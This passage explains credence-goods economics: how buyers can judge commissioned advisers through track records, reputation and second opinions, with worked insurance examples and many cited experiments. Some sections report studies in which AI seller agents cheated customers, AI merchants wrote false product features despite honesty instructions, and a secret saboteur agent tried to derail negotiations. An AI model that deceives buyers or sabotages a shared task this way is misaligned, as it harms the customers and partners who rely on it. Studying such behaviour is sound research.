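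She also has to ask who the earlier clients were. If the policy suited 40% of them and 9.1% of his recommendations to buy it were wrong, then he recommended it to 6.7% of the clients it didn't suit. If it suits only 10% of people in her situation, the same rate would make 37.5% of his recommendations to them wrong, and she should check his advice despite his good record.

### Only checked recommendations count

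Suppose the adviser has sold the premium policy to 200 people. None has complained, and five had the recommendation checked and found it right. The buyer should estimate the chance that the recommendation is wrong at 1/7, or 14%. Counting all 200 sales as successes would wrongly lower the estimate to 0.5%, because a satisfied customer of a credence good may still have bought something she didn't need.

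Complaints are slightly more useful, since they set a minimum for the share of clients the adviser has misled. If 3% of his clients have found out that he misled them, and one in five misled clients ever finds out, he has misled 15%. The buyer will rarely know what fraction of misled clients find out.

The record also depends on who chose the cases. An adviser who supplies five references will pick clients he served well, and clients who check only when something seems odd will find errors more often than if they checked at random. The formula works best with random audits, such as those an insurer or an employer might run.

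### Future business as a penalty

A record can also deter the adviser from lying if clients leave when they catch him. Suppose he faces no fine, but a client who exposes a false recommendation takes away business worth 1,800 to him. The earlier formula, commission / (commission + penalty), gives a required audit rate of 200/2,000, or 10%, compared with 40% under the 300 fine alone.

A client has to come back many times to be worth 1,800. An honest adviser earns 80 per consultation on average, because the policy suits 40% of clients, so 1,800 amounts to between 22 and 23 more consultations. As the relationship nears its end, he has less to lose and she has to audit more:

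| Consultations still to come | Their value to an honest adviser | Required audit rate now |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1,760 | 10% |
| 10 | 800 | 20% |
| 5 | 400 | 33% |
| 1 | 80 | 71% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

A client who plans to move away or retire should check her adviser's advice more often, or at least keep her plans to herself, though most people check less as they get to know an adviser. She can check less if she shares what she finds with his other clients, because he then risks losing their business too.

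### Trust built up to be exploited

Beta updating treats the adviser's past conduct as a fair sample of his future conduct. But an adviser who knows that the buyer will stop checking after nine clean results can be honest nine times and then mislead her whenever it pays.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyzes this danger. A decision-maker does not know whether her adviser is a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who gains from her mistakes. He can become credible only by giving her accurate and valuable information over time. An enemy who lies at the first opportunity loses her trust, which he could otherwise use later, when more is at stake. He therefore behaves like a friend until a lie would gain him more than everything he could still gain from being trusted, and then he lies and the relationship ends.

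In the insurance example, an adviser with 1,800 of future business at stake would not give it up for a commission of 200. But suppose the client asks him about moving her pension, and one option would earn him 3,000. Even if she is certain to find out afterwards, lying would leave him 1,200 better off. To deter him, she would have to check such advice at least 62.5% of the time before acting on it, however many small recommendations he has got right.

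A clean record may then be useless. Suppose half of advisers are always honest, and the other half are opportunists who behave honestly until they are ready to exploit a client. Both kinds pass nine checks, so the record does not help her tell them apart. If the opportunists would exploit her now, the average false-recommendation rate is 0.5 and the wrong share is 43%, although Beta updating gives 9.1%. If three quarters of the opportunists had already been exposed, a clean record would raise the chance that her adviser is honest to 80%. The wrong share would still be 23%, so she should check.

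Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) say that in such models the adviser typically builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. The client gets good advice until then, which Sobel sees as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The client should check whether the adviser's next commission is much larger than the ones on which he built his record.

If both sides know when the relationship will end, the incentive to be honest may disappear from the start. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, set out the argument using a market that lasts sixteen rounds. In the last round a seller has no reputation left to protect, so customers expect him to cheat. Since they will expect this whatever he does in round fifteen, he has no reason to be honest then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier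 round, back to the first.

The insurance buyer can stop this unraveling because she can check before she buys. If she checks everything at the last consultation, the adviser has no reason to lie. That consultation is still worth 80 to him, so he has something to lose by lying at the one before. The unraveling argument is also weaker if nobody knows which consultation will be the last, or if the client thinks the adviser might be honest by nature.

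### When honest advice looks dishonest

Concern for a reputation can also make an honest adviser's advice worse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which this concern destroys the entire benefit of the trade. In the standard illustration, a mechanic either tunes an engine or replaces it. Customers can see which repairs he did before but not which ones the cars needed. He may be honest, or he may be a crook who replaces every engine.

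Suppose that half of all cars need a new engine, and customers initially think there is a 20% chance that a mechanic is a crook. A crook is twice as likely as an honest mechanic to replace the next engine, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is a crook. The chance rises to 33% after one replacement and 50% after two. A tune-up proves that he is honest. Suppose also that customers stay away once the chance that he is a crook reaches 45%.

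Suppose an honest mechanic has just replaced one engine, and customers now think there is a 33% chance that he is a crook. If the next car needs a new engine and he fits one, he loses all his customers. If he cares enough about future business, he will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. Customers can predict this, so at 33% they expect either a crook who always replaces the engine or an honest mechanic who never does. A visit is no longer worthwhile, and they stay away at 33% too. An honest mechanic at 20% then knows that a single replacement will lose him his customers, so he also does only tune-ups, and nobody visits him either. Repeating the argument shows that even a small initial suspicion can close the market.

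In *When is reputation bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) find that such cases have two things in common: customers are free to stay away, and anything the adviser could do to make them want to come might also be taken as a sign of dishonesty. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided if customers, like the mechanic, have long-run objectives. A customer who expects to return can accept one suspicious repair to learn more about the mechanic.

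An insurance buyer creates the same problem if she judges advisers by how often they recommend the premium policy. An honest adviser who has recommended it to several clients in a row may steer the next client to the basic policy, and that client loses 600 if she needed the premium one. A record of checks avoids this, because a recommendation that proves correct counts in the adviser's favor even if it earned him a commission.

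Experiments have found little sign of the effect. Grosskopf and Sarin paired sellers who played repeatedly, some friendly and some unfriendly, with customers who each played only one period. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, reputation helped less than theory predicts and rarely did harm.

### What reputation did in a market with human sellers

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the effect of reputation on sellers of credence goods in a laboratory experiment with 936 students. Each market had four sellers and four customers and ran for sixteen rounds. A customer was equally likely to have a major or a minor problem and did not know which. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only minor problems, while the major treatment cost 6 and solved both kinds. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the customer. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and customers decided whether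 to enter the market or stay out and receive 1.6. The seller then learned what the customer needed, chose a treatment and sent a bill.

The experiment combined four features in all sixteen possible ways:

- *Liability* required the seller to solve the problem, so he could not undertreat.
- *Verifiability* let the customer see which treatment she had received, so he could not bill her for the other one.
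- *Reputation* let customers recognize the sellers they had dealt with, but not see how other customers had fared.
- *Competition* let customers choose among all four sellers after seeing their prices.

If everyone cared only about money, the market would collapse with neither liability nor verifiability, and either one would make it work perfectly. Private reputation alone would change nothing, because participants know which round is last. The table gives results for seven of the sixteen combinations. The last column shows the share of the possible gains from trade, beyond what staying out would yield, that participants achieved.

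| Market | Customers who traded | Undertreatment of major problems | Overcharging | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added feature | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | Impossible | Impossible | 81% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
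| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |

Liability had by far the largest effect, while verifiability had almost none by itself. Sellers rarely chose prices that made both treatments equally profitable, and even then they overtreated in up to 40% of cases. Dulleck and colleagues argue that many sellers cared about how their own earnings compared with the customer's, which could explain both findings. Competition increased trade and cut the average price paid from 7.1 to 5.4, but it did not make sellers more honest. In markets with liability, it also moved most of the gains from sellers to customers.

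Reputation brought in more customers and reduced overcharging, but sellers undertreated as often as before. Customers earned 0.75 per round on average, less than half what they would have received by staying out. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that being able to recognize sellers may have made customers too trusting. Reputation did better when combined with both verifiability and competition. The undertreatment rate was then 36%, compared with 60% under verifiability alone.

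One likely reason for the weak effect is that customers learned little from each visit. A customer with a minor problem got a working result whatever the seller intended, so half of all visits gave no evidence about undertreatment. In the two markets without liability, reputation or competition, customers still treated a good result as reassurance. They traded again in the next round 57% of the time after a treatment that worked and 32% after one that failed. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which customers always discovered cheating, found much larger benefits from reputation.

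The experiment gives some support for judging sellers by their past conduct. In the basic market, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all sixteen rounds, and 13 of the 48 always provided the minor treatment and charged for the major one. When sellers behave this consistently, a few real checks would soon tell the two groups apart.

The results apply less directly to advisers on commission, because sellers in this market set their own prices and mostly cheated by doing too little, whereas a commission set by someone else rewards selling too much. Schneider's field study of car repairs, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, is closer to the commission case. He told some mechanics that he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and others that he was about to leave. The prospect of repeat business did not reduce unnecessary repairs or missed defects, but it lowered the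 average diagnosis fee by about 37%. The mechanics apparently competed for his future business on the fee, the part of the service he could judge.

Making a record public may not help much. Mimra and colleagues found that public information about sellers' pasts did not necessarily reduce fraud. They also found more fraud when sellers competed on price, partly because low prices made a good reputation less valuable.

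### The same market with AI agents

Erlei and Meub had agents based on GPT-5.1 play both sides of this market. All their versions included competition. Some sellers had no stated objective, while others had instructions to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximize the joint payoff of seller and customer. In markets that lasted a single round, customers mostly stayed away unless sellers were liable or wanted to maximize the joint payoff. Over sixteen rounds, sellers cut their prices and most customers entered. The table compares the two kinds of self-regarding AI seller with the human sellers, in markets without liability or verifiability:

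| Sellers and customers | Reputation | Customers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Human | Yes | 85% | 64% | 62% |
| AI, no objective | No | 77% | 100% | 62% |
| AI, no objective | Yes | 88% | 87% | 100% |
| AI, self-interested | No | 67% | 100% | 99% |
| AI, self-interested | Yes | 78% | 100% | 95% |

The effect of reputation on customers' earnings depended on the sellers' instructions. When the sellers had no stated objective, the four customers together earned 184 over the sixteen rounds with reputation and 103 without it. With self-interested sellers, they earned 160 without reputation but only 55 with it, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying out. They could recognize the sellers who had cheated them, but they kept going back once prices were low enough.

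The sellers' instructions mattered far more than their record. When sellers were told to care about fairness or the joint payoff, undertreatment fell below 7% in these markets, with or without reputation. If a buyer's agent could find out the seller's agent's objective, it would therefore learn more from that than from a history of visits.

AI customers also overlooked the clue in the sellers' prices. When customers can verify the treatment, a seller earns more from whichever treatment has the larger markup over cost. In the single-round markets with verifiability, sellers without an objective charged about 4 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one, for markups of 2 and 1, so they had a reason to undertreat. Every customer entered the market, though she could expect a payoff of only 1 from a seller who always chose the minor treatment. Self-interested sellers charged about 5 and 9,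 which made the markups equal and removed the reason to cheat. No customers entered at those prices, though they could have expected a payoff of 3 from an honest seller.

Because customers chose sellers with low prices, trade also became concentrated. In most versions, each seller who had any customers served about three of the four, compared with about 1.5 in the human markets. The prospect of losing future business deters cheating only if customers leave sellers who cheat, and here a dishonest seller could keep them by charging low prices.

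### Penalties based on complaints

An online marketplace usually can't check sellers' claims and has to rely on complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a marketplace should score AI merchants that write their own product listings. The tests used four older models and real product catalogs. When the merchants were under pressure to win sales, 43% to 93% of the features they added to listings were false, even though they had been instructed to be honest.

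A simple penalty in proportion to complaints has two faults. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so honest merchants lose sales too. Customers may also scrutinize a trusted merchant less, so the same lie would draw fewer complaints as the merchant's rating rises. Yang and colleagues' rule corrects for both:

penalty = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the merchant's current rating from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. Complaint rates up to τ carry no penalty. τ was about 7.5%, slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints. With λ at about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with a rating of zero. λ depends on an assumption about how much trust reduces scrutiny, because the marketplace cannot measure this from complaints alone.

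In the simulations, honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under a standard Beta reputation score and 91% under a strong flat penalty. The rule also gave the best combined result for customers and honest merchants with all four models. The penalty worked mainly by reducing the sales of merchants with low ratings. By itself it hardly changed how often the models lied, contrary to the assumption that a seller will respond to a lost reputation. The models lied substantially less only when a short note after a drop in rating prompted them to reconsider what might have cost them sales.

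Another weakness of the standard Beta score is that a long clean record dilutes recent failures. Suppose the insurance adviser has passed 98 checks, which puts his expected wrong share at 1%. If he then started to lie, the buyer would have to catch him eleven times in a row before her estimate rose above 10%.

A common remedy is to multiply all earlier evidence by a forgetting factor, such as 0.9, at each new check. His clean record then counts as no more than ten checks, however long it is, and a single failure can raise the estimate from 8.3% to 16.7%. However, she needs sixteen clean checks instead of nine to get the estimate below 10%, and it can never fall below 8.3%. Forgetting makes particular sense for an AI adviser, because its operator can replace the model or change its instructions overnight.

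### Beta scores compared with a model's own judgment

An AI agent could read the history and judge for itself whom to trust, instead of calculating a score. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in negotiations among five AI agents, one of which secretly wanted the talks to fail. The same agents met in twenty successive games and carried only their trust scores from one to the next. With the Beta method, each agent counted the good and bad behavior it had seen from the others, and a formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9 turned these counts into scores. With the other two methods, each agent scored the others itself, using a fixed rubric in one and its own criteria in the other.

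In the main setting, agents using the Beta method gave the saboteur the lowest score in about 90% to 95% of assessments. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with its own criteria, at 98%, but worse with the rubric, at 74% to 77%. Grok 4.1 Fast did best with the rubric, at 95% to 97%, and worst with its own criteria, at 75% to 89%. The Beta method was not the best for either model, but it was the safest choice when the user did not know which method suited the model.

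Accurate scores helped little until the agents had instructions for using them. In a second setting, with fewer hard bargainers, Grok agents reached a deal in 45.5% of games without trust scores, 35.5% with Beta scores alone, and 68.5% with Beta scores and guidance on how to use them in proposals and votes. Agents given the earlier scores with the guidance reached a deal in 66%, so most of the improvement came from the guidance. The scores still had to be informative, since random scores with the same guidance brought no statistically significant improvement over having no scores. Gemini agents gained less from trust scores, and the guidance made little difference to them.

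The Beta scores were also better for ranking the agents than for judging any one of them. In the main setting, trust in the honest agents rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while trust in the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting value of 0.5. The agents reported much less bad behavior by the saboteur than good behavior by the others. The scores were still enough to pick out the worst of four counterparts. But an insurance buyer with one adviser has nobody to rank him against, and whether she should follow him unchecked depends on whether his wrong share is below 10%.

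## Getting a second opinion

A second opinion can catch wrong recommendations, but it misses some. How many it misses depends mainly on what the second adviser earns and whether he makes the same errors as the first.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose the second adviser in the worked example also knows whether the policy suits the buyer. He would earn the same 200 if she bought it through him and, like the first adviser, he recommends it to half of the buyers it does not suit. Out of 100 buyers, the first adviser recommends the premium policy to 40 it suits and 30 it does not. If the second adviser decides independently whom to mislead, he endorses all 40 of the right recommendations and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The two advisers therefore both recommend the policy to 55 buyers, and it suits 40 of them, so their agreement raises the buyer's confidence from 57% to 73%.

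That changes her choice. She should refuse after one recommendation but buy after two, because only 27% of recommendations are then wrong, below the 37.5% at which buying and refusing cost the same. If she buys whenever both advisers recommend it, she still makes fifteen bad purchases for every seventy first recommendations, an average loss of 214 per first recommendation. Refusing every time would cost her 343. The second opinion is therefore worth at most about 129, whereas a perfect check would be worth 343. If the second adviser charged 100, she would be only 29 better off than if she had refused at once.

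The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of equally biased, independent advisers, using the rates from the experiments on human advisers.

| False-recommendation rate of both advisers | Wrong share after one recommendation | Wrong share after two | Most a second opinion is worth | Most a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | 10% | 1% | 90 | 97 |
| 26.3% | 28% | 9% | 208 | 283 |
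| 34.2% | 34% | 15% | 223 | 339 |
| 50% | 43% | 27% | 129 | 343 |
| 70.9% | 52% | 43% | 0 | 291 |
| 95% | 59% | 58% | 0 | 247 |

If advisers are fairly honest, a second opinion is nearly as good as a perfect check. If both mislead more than 63% of the clients they could mislead, a second opinion is worth nothing, because the buyer should refuse even when both recommend buying. She could ask more advisers, but if they were as bad as the Indian agents may have been, she would need eighteen matching recommendations before buying became the better choice.

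### When both advisers make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the second adviser is no more likely to endorse a wrong recommendation because the first one made it. Real advisers may not be independent. Two agents may have learned from the same sales material, or a second doctor may read the first one's notes before examining the patient. Two dishonest advisers may also both pick out the clients who seem easiest to persuade.

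If the second adviser endorses all thirty of the first one's wrong recommendations, two matching recommendations are right in 40 cases out of 70. That is the same 57% as before, so agreement adds nothing. At this rate of false recommendations, a second opinion has some value only if the second adviser would reject more than six of the thirty. The buyer should therefore ask how often he would be wrong when the first adviser is wrong, which she can't learn from his overall accuracy.

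The client can make a second opinion more independent by choosing an adviser from a different firm, letting him examine the matter himself, and not showing him the first adviser's report.

### Whom to ask

The best second adviser is usually someone who cannot sell the product, even if he knows less about it. If the buyer pays a flat fee to a broker who sells nothing, he might misjudge 20% of the policies that suit her and 20% of those that don't. At a false-recommendation rate of 0.5, acting on his opinion would cost her 154 on average before his fee, so the opinion would be worth about 189. It would be worth more than the opinion of a fully informed adviser on commission unless the broker misjudged at least 28% of cases.

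She could also ask someone with the opposite interest, such as an agent who sells only the basic policy. If he tells her to buy the premium one, he loses a sale, so she can believe him. If he recommends the basic policy, she learns less. Suppose he misleads half of the clients who need the premium policy. His opinion is then worth 171, more than the 129 for a second adviser who shares the first one's bias. The order reverses if the advisers are more honest. When each misleads 26% of the clients he could mislead, a second opinion from an adviser with the opposite bias is worth 170, and one from an adviser with the same bias is worth 208.

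A client should usually follow advice that goes against the adviser's own interest, even if he sometimes makes honest mistakes. Suppose the second adviser wrongly rejects one in ten suitable policies and endorses half of the unsuitable ones. Of every nineteen policies he rejects, four suit the client, but refusing all nineteen costs her an average of 126 per policy, while buying them all would cost her an average of 789 per policy.

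Before a client relies on an adviser's rejection of a product, she should find out whether he gains from it. An adviser who calls her premium policy unsuitable and then offers his own firm's version stands to gain if she buys it.

### How second opinions restrain the first adviser

The possibility of a second opinion can make the first adviser more honest if he has business to lose. In the worked example he earns nothing on the basic policy, so if he lies to a client who needs that policy and she leaves, he earns no less than if he had been honest. If the basic policy paid him 150 instead, honest advice to her would earn him 150, while a false recommendation would earn 200 if she accepted it and nothing if she learned the truth elsewhere. Lying would then earn him less on average than honesty if more than a quarter of such clients learned the truth.

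*Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993) analyzes markets in which the sellers are also the experts who decide what customers need. Customers' search for several opinions or the experts' concern for their reputation can keep these experts honest, depending on the cost of finding another expert and getting another diagnosis. When that cost is low, experts are more likely to give binding estimates in advance, and customers are more likely to shop around. When it is high, customers tend to pay after the work and rely on the expert's concern for reputation.

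If second opinions are the only check on experts, the same problem arises as in the inspection game. Customers who expect honest advice have no reason to pay for a second opinion, and experts whose advice goes unchecked have less reason to be honest. Liu and Moriya (2025) point out in *Search in Credence Goods Markets* that this rules out a fully honest market in Wolinsky's setting, however little a second opinion costs. Experts can instead specialize, with some offering only the minor service and others only the major one. For example, a mechanic who does only tune-ups gains nothing by telling a customer that she needs a new engine.

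In a November 2025 University of Tokyo paper, Liu and Moriya find another way that second opinions can keep experts honest. Patients care about a doctor's manner, and investors about a financial adviser's philosophy, so people have a reason to see several experts even if they expect all of them to be honest. In the model, a customer learns how well an expert suits her when she visits him, but he doesn't know how well he suits her or whether she has visited anyone else. If he recommends the expensive treatment when the cheap one would do, she may leave because she dislikes him and then learn the truth from the next expert.

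How often this happens depends on how choosy she is. She keeps searching until an expert's match value reaches a cutoff *r*, at which another visit costs as much as the improvement she can expect from it:

*s* = λ × E[max(*v* − *r*, 0)]

Here *s* is the cost of a visit, *v* is the next expert's match value, λ is the weight she gives to the match, and E denotes an average. Suppose match values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a visit costs her the equivalent of 0.08 on that scale. The cutoff is then 0.6, so there is a 60% chance that she will want to see another expert after the first visit.

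Honest advice can survive in this model if search costs are low enough and the extra profit from cheating is small relative to the profit from honest work. If cheating is much more profitable, all experts recommend the expensive treatment. A market in that state can become honest more easily when it has many experts. Any one expert who recommends the cheap treatment is certain to win the customer, and he gains more by doing so if he would otherwise have had only a small share of the trade.

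In the model, a platform that matches customers with experts can increase cheating by improving the matches. Suppose the platform removes every expert whose match value is below 0.5. The chance that customers want to leave the first expert falls from 60% to 43%, so cheating is less likely to be discovered and experts can end up cheating more. Price competition can have a similar effect, because it reduces the profit on the cheap treatment and leaves an expert with less to lose.

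The model assumes that experts always diagnose correctly, so it does not cover a second adviser who repeats the first one's mistake. It also assumes that customers care more about honesty than about any difference in how well advisers suit them. A client who stays with an adviser mainly because she likes him does not put this pressure on him to be honest.

### Effort and wasted search

The experts discussed so far know the right answer without effort. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) studies experts who must work to find out what the customer needs, when the customer cannot see whether they did the work. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), in *Reveal it or conceal it*, explain how second opinions help in that model. There are infinitely many possible problems, each with its own treatment, so an expert who guesses will never match another expert's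 recommendation. If the customer buys only after two recommendations match, an expert who guesses never makes a sale.

The same customers also compare prices, and this can undo the benefit. Suppose a proper diagnosis costs a mechanic 30 and gives him an even chance of winning a job on which he earns 100. The diagnosis brings him 50 on average, so it is worth doing. If competition cuts his profit on the job to 50, the diagnosis brings him only 25, so he will not make the effort. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find that competition produces a worse result than is possible even with effort hidden, and that price controls raise welfare by limiting price competition.

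More accurate diagnosis does not guarantee better advice. *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2024) considers experts who can misdiagnose a customer's problem as well as lie about it. If experts are uncertain how to recognize a minor problem, an increase in fraudulent recommendations of major treatment may offset the benefit of more accurate diagnosis.

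Second opinions also use resources, because another expert has to repeat the examination. In a model by Obradovits and Plaickner (2023), customers can search for an informed expert or gamble on a minor treatment from a less qualified firm. Some of this search is wasteful, and the market can even work best when search costs are large. So a rule that made second opinions cheaper might not leave customers better off as a group.

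### Experiments with second opinions

Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, studied laboratory markets where experts both diagnosed problems and sold the treatments. Overtreatment fell significantly when customers could pay for a second opinion. Making the search cheaper led customers to get many more second opinions but did not reduce overtreatment any further.

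The market became more efficient only when search costs were low, because the savings from less overtreatment then exceeded what customers spent on searching. The summary of the 2014 working paper, *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services*, reports the efficiency gain without this condition, so a reader who relied on it would expect too much from expensive second opinions.

Outside the laboratory, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one patient to 180 dentists, and 28% recommended treatment he did not need (*Health Services as Credence Goods*). A 2017 draft gives the details. The patient was a man in his twenties with slight decay in the enamel between two teeth. Four reference dentists had independently agreed that it needed no filling. He visited randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich, showed each the same X-ray, and asked for a diagnosis and a cost estimate. Fifty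 dentists proposed at least one filling, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs.

In half of the visits, he mentioned that he had uploaded the X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. In the draft, 24 of the 90 dentists who heard this recommended fillings, compared with 26 of the 90 who did not hear it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The website offered only diagnoses, so the dentist did not risk losing the treatment to it, which may be why mentioning it had little effect.

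A second opinion could still have helped this patient. If the dentists' errors were independent, two dentists would both have recommended fillings only about 8% of the time. The dentists who overtreated also disagreed with each other, proposing between one and six fillings each and naming thirteen different teeth among them. Two of them might well have agreed that he needed a filling but named different teeth. A patient should therefore compare the details, because agreement on a particular tooth is much stronger evidence than agreement that something needs filling. Similarly, the insurance buyer can ask each adviser which of her needs the basic policy doesn't cover.

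The draft also reports that dentists who recommended unnecessary fillings could offer an appointment after about six working days on average, compared with almost ten for the others. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists with empty slots have more reason to overtreat. Dentists who displayed their price level in the practice, as the rules require, were roughly 16 percentage points less likely to overtreat. A busy practice that displays its price level therefore seems a better place to get a second opinion, though neither sign proves anything about an individual dentist.

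### Whether to reveal the first opinion

A customer who already has one opinion may hope that mentioning it will keep the second adviser honest. Bindra and colleagues tested this at 103 computer repair shops in four German cities. Mystery shoppers brought in computers worth about 750 euros that would not start because the experimenters had destroyed both memory modules. A fair repair price was about 194 euros. Some shoppers only asked for a repair. Others added that another shop had found a hardware problem, which was true but vague. A third group said that the other shop had also called the problem irreparable, which was wrong.

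| What the shopper mentioned | Computers repaired | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| No other opinion | 76% | 189 euros |
| Another shop found a hardware problem | 68% | 212 euros |
| Another shop called it irreparable | 79% | 242 euros |

The differences in repair rates were not statistically significant. Prices were on average about 20% higher when the shopper mentioned another opinion, a significant increase due mainly to the shoppers who passed on the wrong diagnosis. In the published version, *On the value of second opinions* (2021), Bindra and colleagues suggest that the shop may assume a customer on her second visit will accept whatever it proposes, or may think she knows little about computers.

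The 2020 working paper also estimates what three strategies would cost a customer, including diagnosis fees and the price of a new computer if a shop says that she needs one:

- Visiting one shop and following its advice costs 277 euros on average.
- Visiting one shop, mentioning another opinion and following the advice costs 347 euros.
- Visiting two shops, telling neither about the other and taking the cheaper offer costs 223 euros.

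The figure for revealing an opinion is the least certain. About half of its 70-euro difference from the first strategy arises because more shops recommended a new computer when shoppers mentioned another opinion, which could be chance in groups this small. The case for a concealed second opinion is stronger, mainly because it makes the customer less likely to replace a computer that a shop could have repaired. Taking the cheaper of two repair offers saves her only 27 euros on average, less than the extra diagnosis fee of 38 euros. The calculation leaves out her time and travel, so a second visit is not worthwhile if she values them at more than about 53 euros.

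Four of the 33 shops that weren't told about another opinion wrongly advised the shopper to replace the computer. Unless they hoped to sell a new one, they were turning down paid work. An unskilled adviser can therefore be wrong even when his advice goes against his own interest. Bindra and colleagues think incompetence explains most of the failed repairs, since almost anyone can open a repair shop in Germany.

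They also say that their results cast doubt on the laboratory findings of Mimra and colleagues. But the laboratory experiment gave customers the chance to search, while the field experiments measured only the effect of mentioning another opinion, because German repair shops and Swiss dentists already knew that any customer might go elsewhere. The possibility of a second opinion could therefore restrain experts in general even if mentioning one has no effect.

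### How the first adviser responds

Telling the first adviser about a second opinion can make his advice worse. *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) showed this in four online experiments with real payments. A client saw nine of the 900 dots in a grid and estimated how many of the 900 were filled. She earned $5 if she was within ten of the right answer. Her first adviser knew that the answer was 301. He earned $5 if her estimate was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. A second adviser saw the whole grid but did not know the answer, and he earned money only if the client was accurate.

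In the first experiment, with 146 first advisers, those who knew about the second adviser overstated the number of dots by 173 on average, compared with 105 for the others. Of those who knew, 79% gave a figure at least ten dots too high, compared with 51% of the others. Still, 48% of clients with two advisers earned the reward, compared with 29% of those with one.

In the insurance example, a reaction of this size would almost cancel the benefit of a second opinion. If telling the first adviser about the second raised his false-recommendation rate from 0.5 to 0.79, a second adviser whose rate stayed at 0.5 would be worth less than 5 to the buyer, instead of 129.

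In another experiment, first advisers exaggerated more even when a second opinion was merely available. They exaggerated by an average of 112 dots when there was no second adviser, 173 when the client could buy a second opinion for $2, and 183 when she was certain to receive one. Sah and Loewenstein conclude that a second opinion may do most harm when it is available but unused, because clients then get worse advice and nothing to correct it.

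Sah and Loewenstein think the second adviser gave the first one an excuse to be selfish. When the second opinion was free and certain, first advisers admitted to caring more about their own payoff and rated exaggeration as less unethical. The advisers may instead have exaggerated to offset the weight the client would give the second opinion. Sah and Loewenstein doubt this because, in their third experiment, advisers exaggerated least when the second opinion was cheap and expert, and so most likely to influence the client. But an adviser may also see little point in exaggerating to someone who can easily learn the exact number.

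That experiment varied the second adviser's knowledge and price. Expert second advisers knew the answer, while the others saw the grid for only ten seconds.

| Second adviser available | First adviser's average exaggeration | Clients who bought the second opinion | Clients who were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, $0.50 | 70 dots | 79% | 80% |
| Expert, $3 | 115 dots | 48% | 46% |
| Ten-second look, $0.50 | 142 dots | 53% | 16% |
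| Ten-second look, $3 | 157 dots | 18% | 9% |

This experiment had no group with a single adviser, because every first adviser knew that a second opinion was available. In the first two experiments, advisers working alone exaggerated by 120 and 112 dots. The exaggeration of 70 dots in the top row suggests that a cheap expert opinion improved the first adviser's advice, though comparisons between experiments are less reliable than comparisons within one. A buyer with access to such an expert can tell her first adviser. If her second opinion will be expensive or poorly informed, she is better off not mentioning it.

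The prospect of further business also changed how advisers reacted to a second adviser. In the last experiment, 632 first advisers saw the grid but did not know the exact number of dots. They could earn $5 if the client guessed accurately or $8 if the client guessed at least 100 too high. Advisers who expected a single round overstated the number by 46 dots on average when they were the only adviser and by 70 when they knew of a second one. Among those told that the client might return for more rounds or choose someone else, the averages were 37 and 31, which did not differ significantly. A client who may come back therefore takes less risk in telling her adviser that she will ask someone else.

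## How people respond to advisers with a stake

A buyer who learns that her adviser earns a commission should rely on his recommendation less, and how much less depends on how often he misleads people. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people make this correction. They found that advisers exaggerated more when clients knew about the conflict of interest, and that clients did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

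Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, which involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Clients estimated the value of six jars of coins and earned up to $5 for an accurate answer. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for the client. Some advisers earned more when the client's estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. In one group, clients learned from a note in bold type below the suggestion that the adviser gained from high estimates.

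| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, client not told | Adviser gains from high estimates, client told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Client's average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's average earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

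Disclosure raised advisers' average suggestion by $4.00 but clients' average estimate by only $1.33, so clients seem to have discounted the advice more heavily when they knew about the adviser's stake. They still made larger errors and earned about a fifth less than clients who weren't told. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the fall in earnings narrowly missed significance.

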